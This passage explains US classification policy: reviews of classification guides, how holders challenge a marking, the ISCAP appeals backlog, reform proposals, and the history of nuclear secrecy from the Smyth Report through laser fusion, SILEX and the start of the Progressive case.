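Agencies have completed three rounds of fundamental classification guidance reviews. The first covered 25 agencies, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012). The second covered 21, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) published results for several defence organisations. The third round, in 2022, covered 18 agencies. The table also includes figures from the National Reconnaissance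 Office's *Final Report on Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2012).

| Round | Organisation | Guides at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | All agencies | 3,103 | 869 cancelled or merged |
| 2012 | Navy | 988 | 248 eliminated |
| 2012 | Army | 417 | 72 eliminated |
| 2012 | Air Force | 306 | 44 eliminated |
| 2012 | DARPA | 159 | 25 eliminated |
| 2012 | National Reconnaissance Office | 67 | 37 cancelled or merged |
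| 2017 | All agencies | 2,865 | 221 cancelled, 533 merged, 14 written; 2,154 left |
| 2017 | Navy | 936 | Reduced to 421 |
| 2017 | Army | 486 | 77 eliminated |
| 2017 | DARPA | 189 | 29 cancelled |
| 2022 | All agencies | 2,460 | Reduced to 2,116 |
| 2022 | Department of Defense | 2,139 | 283 cancelled, 92 merged or replaced; 1,810 left |

A few organisations made most of the reductions. The Navy cut 515 guides in 2017, when the total for all agencies fell by 711. In 2022 the Defense Department accounted for 329 of the 344 guides that disappeared.

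The number of guides also rose again between rounds. The Army finished the 2012 round with 345 guides and started the next with 486. DARPA went from 134 to 189, and the Navy from 740 to 936. Some growth is natural because new programs need new guides, but poor records also distort the totals. During the 2012 review, the Defense Department's count rose from 1,799 to 2,070 in about four months as its organisations reported more guides.

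The reviews also revealed missing guidance. The Defense Department identified a need for 11 new guides in 2022, and its European Command found information systems that had no classification guidance.

### Did fewer guides mean fewer secrets?

By July 2011, the Defense Department had already cancelled 82 guides, which nobody could then cite to classify new documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fundamental Review Yields Reduction in Scope of Secrecy* called this a "real, non-rhetorical reduction" in what the government could keep secret.

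By the end of the 2012 round, the Federation of American Scientists was less sure of the value of cancelling guides, because cancelling one changes little if its program has ended or another guide covers the same facts. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, eliminated 13 guides, but current guides already covered everything in them, and the agency declassified nothing. DARPA declassified no broad category of information.

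Later rounds had similar results. In 2017 agencies merged more than twice as many guides as they cancelled, and the Federation of American Scientists found that most of the cancelled guides covered programs that had ended or technology no longer in use. In 2022 the Defense Department reported changing how long information stayed secret in only four cases, three of which lengthened the period. The public part of its report doesn't give the number of facts the department declassified.

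Some agencies have loosened their restrictions on information. In 2012 the National Reconnaissance Office lowered the classification of five topics or categories, and the information it declassified included the identity of a company that built its satellites. In 2017 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cut from 95 to 15 the number of its decisions that barred foreign nationals from seeing information. That made more information available to allies, but not necessarily to the public.

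The number of new classification decisions is also a poor measure of the reviews' effect. Original decisions fell by 43 percent between 2010 and 2011, but ISOO attributed this mainly to greater use of guides. An engineer who used to ask an official about a fact could now look it up in a guide and mark it Secret herself, so the fact stayed secret without adding to the count of original decisions. In fiscal year 2017, when agencies completed the second round, original decisions rose by 49 percent to 58,501. Agencies estimated that they made about 49 million derivative decisions that year.

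The evidence therefore suggests that the reviews mostly merged documents and removed obsolete ones, and produced a modest number of real declassifications. Merging can still make classification more accurate. In 2018 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, set out to combine 150 guides containing 3,500 decisions into four guides. Its staff removed duplicates, asked experts to settle conflicts, and wrote a statement of the likely damage for every classified entry. A similar exercise at the Navy would probably have exposed the disagreement between Petrel and Gannet.

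Simplifying guides can also increase secrecy. When intelligence agencies planned to drop the Confidential level, the Federation of American Scientists reported that some information would become unclassified but other information would move up to Secret.

Agencies also cannot always merge their guides. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Supplemental Study to the Fiscal Year 2017 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2017) describes failed attempts in 2008 and 2015 to write one guide for all the intelligence agencies. The agencies differed too much in their classification levels, methods of protection and rules for sharing with foreign governments. The office did issue common guidance on intelligence budgets in June 2017.

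The number of guides doesn't measure how much an agency keeps secret. The CIA (2012) had only one comprehensive guide, so merging guides could not have lowered its total. A better measure would be how many entries each agency declassified, downgraded or gave an earlier declassification date. In January 2012, ISOO's director told agencies to report something similar, as far as possible: how much information was no longer classified because of the review. The Defense Department's report that June didn't include an estimate.

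## Challenging a guide's decisions

Moreno's report still includes the transmitter's peak power, which is Confidential under the Gannet guide but not under the Petrel guide. Suppose she learns that the maker advertises the same transmitter to airports, with the same peak power. She then thinks the Gannet entry is wrong, and she can either ask about it informally or challenge it formally.

### Asking the guide's owner

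Moreno's simplest option is to phone the contact named in the Gannet guide. He may tell her that the Navy modified its transmitters and that the real figure is higher than advertised. Or he may agree with her and take the matter to the Gannet official, the only person who can approve a new level.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) encourages such informal questions in its regulation, partly to limit the number of formal challenges. Most disputes are probably settled informally, but nobody can say what share, because the published statistics count only formal challenges. A writer usually needs a marking within the week and a formal ruling can take several months. She may also not want to start a formal dispute with an office she works with. Some people have had no formal procedure to use, since ISOO reported that only 76 percent of agencies had set one up in fiscal year 2017,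 although the order requires it.

An informal question carries no deadline for a reply and no right of appeal. If the Gannet contact promises to look into the matter and forgets, Moreno can only ask again or file a challenge.

### Filing a formal challenge

Under section 1.8 of Obama's order, authorised holders who believe in good faith that information has the wrong classification status are "encouraged and expected" to challenge that status. They can also argue that an unclassified fact should be secret. An authorised holder is anyone with approved access to the information, including people outside the agency that classified it. Cleared engineers at Petrel's antenna maker qualify, but a journalist with a leaked copy of Moreno's report doesn't.

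The challenge must be in writing and go to an original classification authority with jurisdiction over the information. It can be very short, and Moreno only needs to ask why the transmitter's peak power is Confidential. The Gannet official must then be able to defend the entry in writing and describe the damage that disclosure could cause, perhaps for the first time.

The official who made the decision may be the first to consider a challenge to it, so the order requires agencies to offer a review by an impartial official or panel. Agencies must also log each challenge and keep it out of the queue for requests from the public.

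Suppose Moreno files on 3 May 2027. The regulation and the appeals panel's own rules set these limits:

| Step | Time limit | Moreno's case |
|---|---|---|
| The Navy gives a first written response | 60 days from filing | 2 July 2027 |
| If the Navy hasn't responded, she may go to the appeals panel, ISCAP | 120 days from filing | 31 August 2027 |
| If the Navy refuses on 2 July and she appeals within the Navy that day, it answers the appeal | 90 days from receiving it | 30 September 2027 |
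| She appeals to ISCAP | 60 days from the final decision or the missed deadline | 30 October 2027 if the Navy never responded; 29 November if it ignored her internal appeal |

The Navy can miss the 60-day limit without penalty if it acknowledges the challenge and gives a date for its answer. Moreno must keep marking the figure Confidential until someone with the authority to declassify it does so.

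An agency does not have to process a challenge to information that someone else challenged in the past two years or that is the subject of a lawsuit. Under ISOO's *The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Bylaws, Rules, and Appeal Procedures* (2012), the panel also won't hear an appeal if the information went through a public-records or declassification review in the past two years. A historian's request for the transmitter's specifications could therefore block Moreno's appeal, even if she knew nothing about the request.

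Agencies must ensure that nobody retaliates against a good-faith challenger. A supervisor who punished Moreno for a challenge would violate the order and could face a reprimand, suspension or dismissal. But neither the order nor the regulation sets out how she could prove that a poor performance review was a reprisal. Agencies must also keep a secure channel for complaints about wrong classification, which may suit someone who doesn't want a dispute with her own office.

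### Who sits on the appeals panel

ISCAP has six regular members, all of them senior officials. The National Security Advisor and the office of the director of national intelligence each send one, as do the National Archives and the Justice, State and Defense Departments. The CIA may also vote on cases involving its own information. At least five members must be present, and a majority of those present must agree to overturn an agency's decision. The panel can also uphold the decision or send the matter back to the agency. If the agency loses, its head has 60 days to ask the president to overrule the panel, and the information stays classified while the president decides.

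Few challenges reach the panel. In fiscal year 2024 it decided one, from a holder of classified information at the NSA. The panel upheld the classification but told the NSA to mark the information in smaller portions, according to ISOO. Such a ruling can help a challenger who loses on the main point, because colleagues can then see which sentences they may share.

### How many people challenge, and how many succeed

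| Fiscal year | Formal challenges | Overturned in whole or part |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About as many as in 2016 | Over 40 percent |
| 2016 | 954 | 17.5 percent |
| 2017 | 721 | 8 percent |

The 2015 figures come from Aftergood (2017), *Number of New Secrets in 2016 At New Low*, and the others from ISOO. In 2017 agencies made roughly 68,000 derivative classification decisions for every formal challenge. Many of those decisions repeated the same facts, so the ratio overstates how rarely people question a secret, but challenges are clearly uncommon.

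Formal challenges come from very few places. In 2016 the military's Pacific Command produced 496 of the 954 challenges, while the Justice Department produced one. In 2017 the Defense Department accounted for 677 of the 721, and the six largest intelligence agencies together reported three. ISOO's *Report to the President* for 2016 regarded the Defense Department's numbers as a sign of a strong program. Pacific Command is also unlikely to have had hundreds of times as many doubtful markings as the intelligence agencies, which suggests that people elsewhere don't know about the procedure, don't trust it or settle their disputes informally.

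This concentration makes the falling success rate hard to interpret. Officials may have made better decisions in 2017 or become less willing to admit mistakes. One command may also have moved the government-wide figure on its own by changing the kind of challenge it filed.

The data are not very reliable. CIGIE (2019), the council of federal inspectors general, reported that ten of 13 inspectors general had found discrepancies in their agencies' annual classification statistics in 2013, and that seven still found problems in 2016. ISOO's report for 2018 omitted the number of formal challenges, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019).

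### What outsiders can do

Although a member of the public can't challenge a row in the Petrel guide, she can ask the government to release a particular record, and an agency may then have to reconsider whether the facts in it should stay secret.

| Route | Who may use it | What the person asks for | Who hears the last appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification challenge | Authorised holders | A different status for the information | ISCAP, unless the president overrules it |
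| Mandatory declassification review | Most members of the public | Declassification of a record she can describe | ISCAP, unless the president overrules it |
| Freedom of Information Act | Members of the public | Release of records | The federal courts |

Anyone requesting a mandatory declassification review must describe the record well enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. A historian could ask for the report on Petrel's April 2027 sea trial if he knew it existed, but not for everything the Navy has over-classified. Some intelligence files and the current president's White House papers are exempt from review. If the record contains another agency's secrets, that agency must review them too. Agencies can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is classified.

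Agencies fully declassified the records in about 51 percent of the requests they closed in fiscal year 2017, and partly declassified them in another 40 percent. But by then, 20,556 requests had gone unresolved for more than a year.

#### How courts treat classification

A requester can sue under the Freedom of Information Act if an agency withholds records. To withhold classified records, the agency must show that an executive order authorises the secrecy and that the records are "in fact properly classified" under that order. *Exemption 1*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reproduces the clause that sets these conditions.

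Congress added the second condition in 1974, a year after the Supreme Court ruled in *EPA v. Mink* that the act did not let judges inspect classified documents to check the government's claim. Judges may now read the records in private, and the agency has to justify withholding them. But judges give substantial weight to an official's sworn statement about the likely damage from disclosure, because they consider themselves poorly qualified to predict how a foreign government would use a fact. In *Wolf v. CIA* (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency's justification is sufficient if it seems logical or plausible.

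Plausibility is a low standard, so the Navy could meet it by arguing that the transmitter's peak power would help an enemy design a jammer, even if every airport already had the figure. A requester usually does better by showing that the government has officially released the same information, or that the sworn statement is too vague to assess, than by disputing the harm.

Going to court can still be quicker than waiting for ISCAP. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, asked four agencies on 7 August 2026 for the text of the government's framework for AI companies, and it sued on 1 September. The group argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would be valuable for only weeks because Congress was about to decide whether to renew a related law.

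### The panel's backlog

ISCAP has often released information that agencies had refused to release. Between 1996 and 2019, it ruled on 3,168 documents in declassification appeals. It declassified 32 percent in full and 43 percent in part, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019).

It has ruled on fewer and fewer cases, however.

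| Fiscal year | Appeals received | Appeals decided | Appeals waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 87 | 49 | 221 |
| 2018 | 106 | 37 | 1,250 |
| 2019 | 60 | 24 | 1,286 |
| 2024 | 34 | 14 | About 1,200 |

At its 2024 rate, the panel would need more than 80 years to decide the appeals now waiting. That year it also closed 44 appeals without a ruling, because they didn't qualify or the requester had withdrawn them. If those closures continued at the same rate, the panel would need about 20 years to clear the backlog.

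LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that three researchers had filed more than two-thirds of the appeals pending before ISCAP, and that one of the three had filed 424. In its report for fiscal year 2017, ISOO complained that a handful of people were monopolising the panel. LLRX puts more of the blame on the agencies. They rarely answer a request within a year, and after that the requester can go straight to ISCAP. In 2019 the panel's staff asked people with pending appeals whether they still wanted a decision, and nobody withdrew.

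### What Notice 2026-05 changed

On 17 August 2026, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, issued new instructions for handling these appeals. He wrote that more than half of the docket was there because agencies had missed their deadlines, so the panel was doing work that agencies should have done first.

The ISOO (2026) notice gives agencies 60 days to send the panel the records it needs for an appeal, or to explain the delay and say when they will send them. The panel will also look for cases that agencies never answered and vote on whether to return them. If a case is returned, the agency has another year to decide an initial request, or 180 days to decide an internal appeal, plus 30 days for the panel's staff to notify it. The case stays on the panel's docket in the meantime.

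The panel already had the power to return cases. The new schedule lets its staff track them, but the notice sets no penalty for an agency that misses the second deadline, so a historian who has already waited ten years could still have no decision after that deadline passes.

The part of the notice about precedent matters more for classification guides, because agencies must now update their guides to reflect ISCAP decisions and consider those decisions in later reviews. LLRX had complained that agencies didn't treat the panel's decisions as guidance, so researchers had to contest the same kind of secret repeatedly. A secrecy period in a guide doesn't bind the panel. Thomas wants to choose cases that could settle many others, and he plans to have ISOO's inspectors check that agencies have changed their guides.

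Suppose the panel declassifies the peak power of Gannet's transmitter after a historian's appeal. The Gannet official would have to revise her guide, which would solve Moreno's problem without her having to bring a challenge. The effect on other radars would be less clear. Another official could argue that her transmitter is newer or that its power reveals more, so officials would need the panel's reasons to know how far the ruling extends. LLRX reported in 2024 that the panel published no real written opinions. Thomas has promised that the panel's rulings will give agencies thorough directions on changing their guidance.

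### The Drake email

Anyone inside or outside the government can also complain to ISOO that an agency has broken the classification rules. The best-known complaint came from J. William Leonard, who had run ISOO from 2002 to 2008.

The case concerned Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official who had objected to waste and to the agency's surveillance programs and had been in touch with a newspaper reporter. In April 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. Five were for keeping documents containing defence secrets, including an email called "What a Success", which the NSA had marked Secret. Leonard agreed to testify for Drake as an expert on classification.

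In June 2011, shortly before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten charges against Drake, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service.

In July Leonard asked ISOO to seek punishment for the officials at the NSA and the Justice Department who had classified the email or relied on its classification in court. He argued that nothing in the email met the standards for secrecy, and he called this the most deliberate case of improper classification he had seen. By then the NSA had decided that the email no longer needed protection. ISOO rejected the complaint in December 2012 because it found no violation that called for sanctions.

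A later declassification doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, since information can lose its sensitivity. But the man who had overseen the classification system for years thought the email contained no secrets, though his old office found that classifying it broke no rules. An official only has to judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, and it is hard to prove that judgement unreasonable enough to deserve punishment.

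Even if ISOO had agreed with Leonard, it could not have disciplined anyone. Under the order, its director reports a violation to the agency, whose leaders decide what to do. They must withdraw classification authority from anyone who shows reckless disregard for the standards or a pattern of error, but one email would hardly establish a pattern. The people who classified the email risked a reprimand or, at worst, losing their jobs, whereas Drake could have received decades in prison over documents that included it.

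### Who should have the last word

Lauren Harper proposed a broader overhaul in September 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, she calls on Congress to:

- write the rules for classification into law and define "damage to the national security" strictly
- fine senior leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, and pay staff who win good-faith challenges
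- require audits, and make agencies spend a sum equal to 10 percent of their classification costs on declassification
- let the National Archives declassify other agencies' old records in its custody

The last proposal conflicts most directly with the present system, in which the agency that classified a fact normally decides when to release it. The government's main reason for this system is that the classifying agency knows what the fact could reveal. An archivist who found the model number of Petrel's chip in a parts list would have no way of knowing that it gave away the radar's frequency. Agencies might also share less with one another if the recipient could publish what they sent. Harper objects that the CIA can block the release of a document that the State Department has approved. She attributes such disputes to a lack of objective standards, but the CIA may sometimes know about a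 source that the State Department doesn't.

ISCAP's record is evidence against leaving the decision entirely to the originating agency. The panel's members come mostly from agencies with many secrets of their own, yet they released at least part of three-quarters of the documents they reviewed. That share doesn't measure how often agencies are wrong, because researchers choose which cases to appeal, many documents had aged for years before the panel saw them, and some agencies had never given an answer.

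The argument from knowledge also weakens with time, because the people who understood a secret have often left by the time its records are 25 years old. LLRX reports that agencies struggle to find qualified reviewers for many old records. Harper's proposal for the archives applies to records at least 25 years old. It would not affect a report on Petrel until the 2050s, so it poses little risk to current programs but does nothing to correct current guides.

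A more modest reform would extend an existing rule to appeals that ISCAP sends back to agencies. If the National Declassification Center, part of the National Archives, refers a record to another agency and gets no final decision within a year, the order automatically declassifies that agency's information in the record. Applying this rule to the returned appeals would give agencies a reason to meet the new deadlines. Some might respond with bulk refusals, but requesters would at least have a decision to appeal.

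Paying successful challengers would improve guides more than fining agency leaders. The people who use a guide every day are the most likely to notice a bad entry, and they now gain nothing by reporting it. Only 58 challenges succeeded in 2017, so the awards would cost little. Fines would be harder to apply fairly because nobody has a reliable measure of over-classification. Harper's audits would have to come first.

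Her spending rule would have provided about $1.8 billion in 2017, when the government spent $18.39 billion on classification. More money would pay for more reviewers, but ISOO concluded in that year's report that low declassification rates probably came from reviewers correctly following overly cautious guidance. Hiring more reviewers without changing the guidance would mostly speed up decisions to withhold records.

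Legislation could change those instructions. In 1997 a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged Congress to allow classification only where there was a demonstrable need. Defenders of the present system reply that protecting such information is part of the president's constitutional role, and that an executive order is easier to adapt than a statute. Congress sometimes intervenes over particular secrets. In a law cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025), it told the Director of National Intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the attacks of 11 September 2001, but left the intelligence agencies to judge what was appropriate. Congress has gone much further for nuclear weapons, by defining in an act what is secret.

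## How nuclear technology's secrecy boundary was drawn and redrawn

Scientists began to restrict nuclear information before Congress did. After researchers at the University of California discovered plutonium in December 1940, a team under Glenn Seaborg sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war, according to *Inference*. The Manhattan Project then treated everything about atomic energy as secret. Its leaders gave little thought to separating harmless facts from dangerous ones until 1945, when the government wanted to tell the public what it had built.

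### The rules for the Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that a uranium bomb worked, and the bombing of Nagasaki three days later revealed that a plutonium bomb did too. On 11 August 1945 the government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, had written rules for what the report could include. Quist reproduces them in *Security Classification of Information*. To be included, a fact had to meet at least one condition in every row of this table.

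| Test | Either | Or |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Readers need it for a reasonable understanding of the whole project | It is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists |
| Novelty | Competent scientists generally know it | They could deduce or guess it, knowing that the project succeeded |
| Danger | It has no real bearing on making atomic bombs | Fifteen scientists in a college laboratory could discover it within a year |

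Smyth could print a property of uranium that helped to explain the project if foreign physicists could guess its value and a college laboratory could measure it within a year. If measuring it required an enormous plant, he could print it only if it had no real bearing on making bombs. He had to leave out the construction of the bomb.

The novelty test took account of what Hiroshima had revealed, so more facts now counted as deducible.

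According to the Nuclear Museum, the historian Alex Wellerstein sees a tension in the report between openness and secrecy. The report told citizens about a weapon their government had built in secret, but it also marked the limit of what could be disclosed. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001) records that the guidance that followed in 1946 released all information within its scope.

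### The Tolman committee and the guide of 1946

Universities and companies wanted far more information than the Smyth Report contained. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy for releasing the rest. Tolman assembled a committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Frank Spedding, the chemist who later called industrial know-how the real secret.

The committee doubted that hiding scientific information could make the country safer in the long run. It saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would weaken the United States "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. It then listed reasons for and against releasing a fact:

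| Reasons to release | Reasons to withhold |
|---|---|
| It would advance science or technology, including military nuclear technology | Disclosure would endanger military security |
| People outside the project already largely know it | Disclosure would weaken the American position in international discussions |
| Others could readily obtain it by theory or minor experiments | Disclosure would endanger patents |

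The committee counted progress in military technology as a reason for openness because it expected American weapons scientists to benefit from openness too. It considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release but decided against it. People who draft defense classification guides now have to ask whether they can protect a fact. The committee also expected the weight of each reason to change as science and international relations changed.

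Using these criteria, the committee sorted the project's main topics into three groups. It recommended releasing the first group immediately and keeping the third secret. The second group, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, held information whose release would serve the national welfare and long-term security. President Truman approved the policy, and Groves had his staff turn it into a declassification guide dated 30 March 1946.

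Few people saw the whole guide, because a complete list of topics would have given an overall picture of the project. The staff issued six separate guides, and each reviewer received only the ones he needed. Before a document could be released, the director of the organisation that held it and an expert reviewer both had to check it. If they agreed, a declassification officer made the final decision. If they disagreed, a senior reviewer settled the matter.

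At first the Army blocked publication of any fact the guides didn't expressly release. Several scientists objected that the committee had meant to leave details to the reviewers' judgement, and the Army soon gave way. In August 1946 the senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

The system released about 500 documents by the end of 1946. During 1947, some 120 reviewers examined about 1,200 more and recommended releasing over 1,000 of them. Treating everything as secret had therefore kept many documents secret that experts were willing to publish. The figures can't be used to estimate how much of the whole archive was harmless, because people probably submitted the documents they thought safest.

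### Secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act gave the Manhattan Project's practice of secrecy a legal basis. It created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a category of information called Restricted Data. Since 1954 the category has covered "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data the government has declassified or removed from the category.

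Unlike the executive order, which leaves a fact open until an official classifies it, the Atomic Energy Act makes a fact about bomb design secret until an official releases it, even if nobody in government has heard of it. Lawyers call such information "born classified". The Atomic Energy Commission's early guides were therefore declassification guides, which mainly recorded what officials had released. The commission did not replace its main one with a "Classification Policy Guide" until 1960.

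The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's secrets, applies the Act through part 1045 of its regulations, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The table compares these rules with the executive-order system.

| | Executive order | Atomic Energy Act and part 1045 |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Open until an official classifies it | Presumed secret, if it fits the definition, until the Energy Department decides |
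| Who makes the first decision | More than 1,600 original authorities | The director of the department's Office of Classification |
| Private research | Normally beyond reach | The energy secretary or deputy secretary may classify it |
| End of secrecy | A date or event | No automatic end; officials must find that publication poses no undue risk |
| Last appeal in a challenge | ISCAP, unless the president overrules it | The Energy Department |

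The 1946 Act allowed the AEC to release information only if it could do so "without adversely affecting" national defence and security. This test was hard to satisfy because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. In 1954 Congress changed the test to allow releases that posed no "undue risk", because it wanted industry to build nuclear power stations. From April 1955 the AEC released most information on civilian reactors.

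The present regulation softens the default further. To keep a new fact secret, the director must find that it fits the definition and that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. As under the executive order, the director cannot classify the fact if there is significant doubt. The director must also consider whether publication would help public debate, education or economic growth, benefits that Quist wanted all classification officials to weigh.

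The director starts from lists of presumptions. Detailed weapon designs, the weaknesses of American warheads and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are presumed secret, while basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of production processes are presumed open. For production, the boundary therefore depends on the amount of detail. A textbook may explain the theory of a process but not how to make its crucial component.

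Another category, Formerly Restricted Data, mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where they are deployed. Despite its name, it is still classified. The Energy and Defense Departments jointly move information into this category so that the armed forces can handle it much like other military secrets.

### Appointed classifiers

Most people with a clearance can mark ordinary classified documents, but only trained Restricted Data derivative classifiers may mark nuclear ones. Their agency must normally appoint them in writing, by name or position, and they must retrain every two years. They may decide only on subjects they know, so a reactor engineer can't classify warhead information. If Petrel were a nuclear weapon, Moreno would need this training, but not the written appointment, because she is a Defense Department civilian.

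When a classifier finds no guide or marked source that covers a fact, the question goes to the Office of Classification, which has 30 days to point to existing guidance and 90 days to make a new decision. In the meantime, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret. Moreno faced a similar gap over Petrel's restart time, but whether she had to protect the figure depended on her own concern.

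A classifier may not declassify anything without separate authority, and the Energy Department must review documents that may contain Restricted Data before anyone publishes them. This arrangement lets people who understand the subject make the decisions, but creates queues. The Sandia experiments suggest that it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

In 1948 the AEC began listing fields of research in which secrets were unlikely to arise. Laboratory directors could release reports in those fields themselves, without waiting in the review queues. In 1949 more than half of the technical papers that AEC laboratories published came out this way.

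### How laser fusion became open

Fusion joins light atoms and releases energy, as in the sun and the hydrogen bomb. In laser fusion, lasers compress a small pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse. The method might one day power a city, but it resembles a very small thermonuclear explosion, so the same experiment can interest both energy researchers and weapons designers.

A different approach, which holds the hot fuel in a magnetic field, came out of secrecy quickly. In 1955 the AEC had released only its interest in controlled fusion and the names of the sites working on it. By 1959 it had released everything about that program. The Department of Energy's list shows that laser fusion took much longer:

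| Year | What the government released | What it still kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Work on lasers up to 100 gigawatts and 1 kilojoule a pulse | More powerful lasers, and any use of a laser that ignited fusion fuel |
| 1972 | Compressing a pellet made of one material; varying the laser's power during a pulse | Layered pellets |
| 1974 | The design and performance of layered pellets | The use of trapped radiation to compress fuel |
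| 1979 | The bare fact that trapped radiation can compress and ignite a separate piece of fuel | Nearly all the details |
| 1990 | General sketches of such targets, without dimensions | Most data on larger radiation-driven capsules |
| 1993 | Most information on laboratory capsules up to 1 centimetre across that absorb up to 10 megajoules | Targets that reveal weapon designs, and many results from secret computer codes |

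The AEC's own papers show why it reconsidered. In November 1970 its secretary circulated a draft letter to experts the AEC wanted to consult. The letter, in McCool's *Laser Classification Panel* (1970), warned that American scientists outside the AEC's program and some foreign scientists were working extensively on laser fusion. Some were following the same paths as the AEC's weapons designers. Since the Act applied to every American citizen, a university physicist could enter a secret field without knowing it existed.

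The AEC still leaned towards secrecy but wanted university researchers to have as much freedom as possible. It planned to ask the panel whether it could relax secrecy about varying the laser's power during a pulse. An October 1970 bulletin had classified that technique as Secret when used to compress fuel more efficiently, and the AEC declassified it in 1972.

Wellerstein gives much of the credit to Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons and then began filing patents on laser fusion. According to Inverse, the patents led the government to declassify some of its own earliest laser fusion work. Brueckner's company, KMS Fusion, achieved less than he had promised and eventually fell apart.

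One of the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories gave another reason for openness in a May 1971 letter, reproduced in the commission's *Laser Classification Panel* (1971). The laboratory suggested that declassification would spur at least as much work in the United States as abroad. Its staff broadly agreed with the panel about the lasers but were more divided over the pellets and how to compress them. The lasers are easy to separate from the pellets because a powerful laser has many uses, while a pellet design may reveal how a bomb works.

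The government took longest to release the idea of trapped radiation. The 1970 bulletin listed a radiation channel around a capsule among the designs that had to be kept secret. The government released the general principle in 1979, a few facts about the surrounding chamber in 1988 and sketches in 1990. In 1993 it released nearly all information on laboratory chambers that reached no more than 350 electronvolts, or about four million degrees Celsius.

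*Veil of Secrecy Is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (Physics Today, 1994) reports that the government's announcement acknowledged that researchers abroad had already published similar work. The release was also part of a wider "openness initiative" by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary after the Cold War. Foreign publication had made the secrets less valuable, but releasing them in one step required a secretary who wanted to do so.

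After the 1993 decision, scientists could publish their experiments on an unclassified target, but many of the calculations that LASNEX, a secret computer code, had produced for that target remained classified. The government released the code's results for such targets in April 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions*.

For decades, outsiders would have struggled to follow these changes. The department acknowledges that news of a declassification usually reached only the classification officers who needed it. The last edition of its list of declassification decisions, dated 2002, became public only after a records request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*. Publishing the list matters almost as much as the decisions in it, because scientists can hardly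 use declassified information freely if they don't know it has been declassified.

### SILEX and private inventions

Laser enrichment uses lasers to separate the kind of uranium that fuels reactors and bombs from the far more common kind. In 1992, the Australian company Silex Systems began developing a laser enrichment process called SILEX. In 1996, the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it.

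In June 2001 the energy secretary classified parts of SILEX as Restricted Data, although the information came from private work. The notice in the Federal Register (2001) names the companies and the process but doesn't identify the classified parts.

Under President Carter's 1978 executive order, the government could classify the results of private research only if they drew on secrets it had shared with the researcher or if it had acquired a proprietary interest in them. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, quotes this rule. The Atomic Energy Act has no such requirement, because it covers "all data" on its subjects.

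Critics objected to the idea that privately generated information could be Restricted Data. In 1998 the Energy Department responded with a rule that only the secretary or deputy secretary could classify private information, in writing and with public notice. The first notice under that rule covered SILEX, a laser enrichment technology, and its owners did not contest the decision, according to Secrecy News (2001). The department's classification director later recalled at least one other private technology that had been classified, also a form of laser enrichment, the Federation of American Scientists reported in a correction.

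Suppose a chemist with no government contract finds a cheaper way to enrich uranium. The regulation presumes that new information within the definition is secret, but it also requires the secretary or deputy to classify private information in writing. It doesn't clearly say whether she may email a colleague before either official acts. A cautious chemist would ask the department first, but that would give the department her information before it had any formal decision to defend.

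SILEX supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. As far as the notice shows, a small foreign company reached the idea without American secrets, so the United States could not count on being alone in the field. But building a working plant takes more than the idea. Although regulators later licensed a plant in North Carolina that would use SILEX, the Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* describes laser enrichment as commercially unproven despite work since the 1980s. The remaining details could save another country years of effort. Energy Department reviewers had nevertheless recommended in the early 1990s that Congress remove private information from the Restricted Data category.

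### The *Progressive* case

The best-known test of the government's power over private information came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret". According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the government offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, but the magazine refused. On 9 March, federal judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

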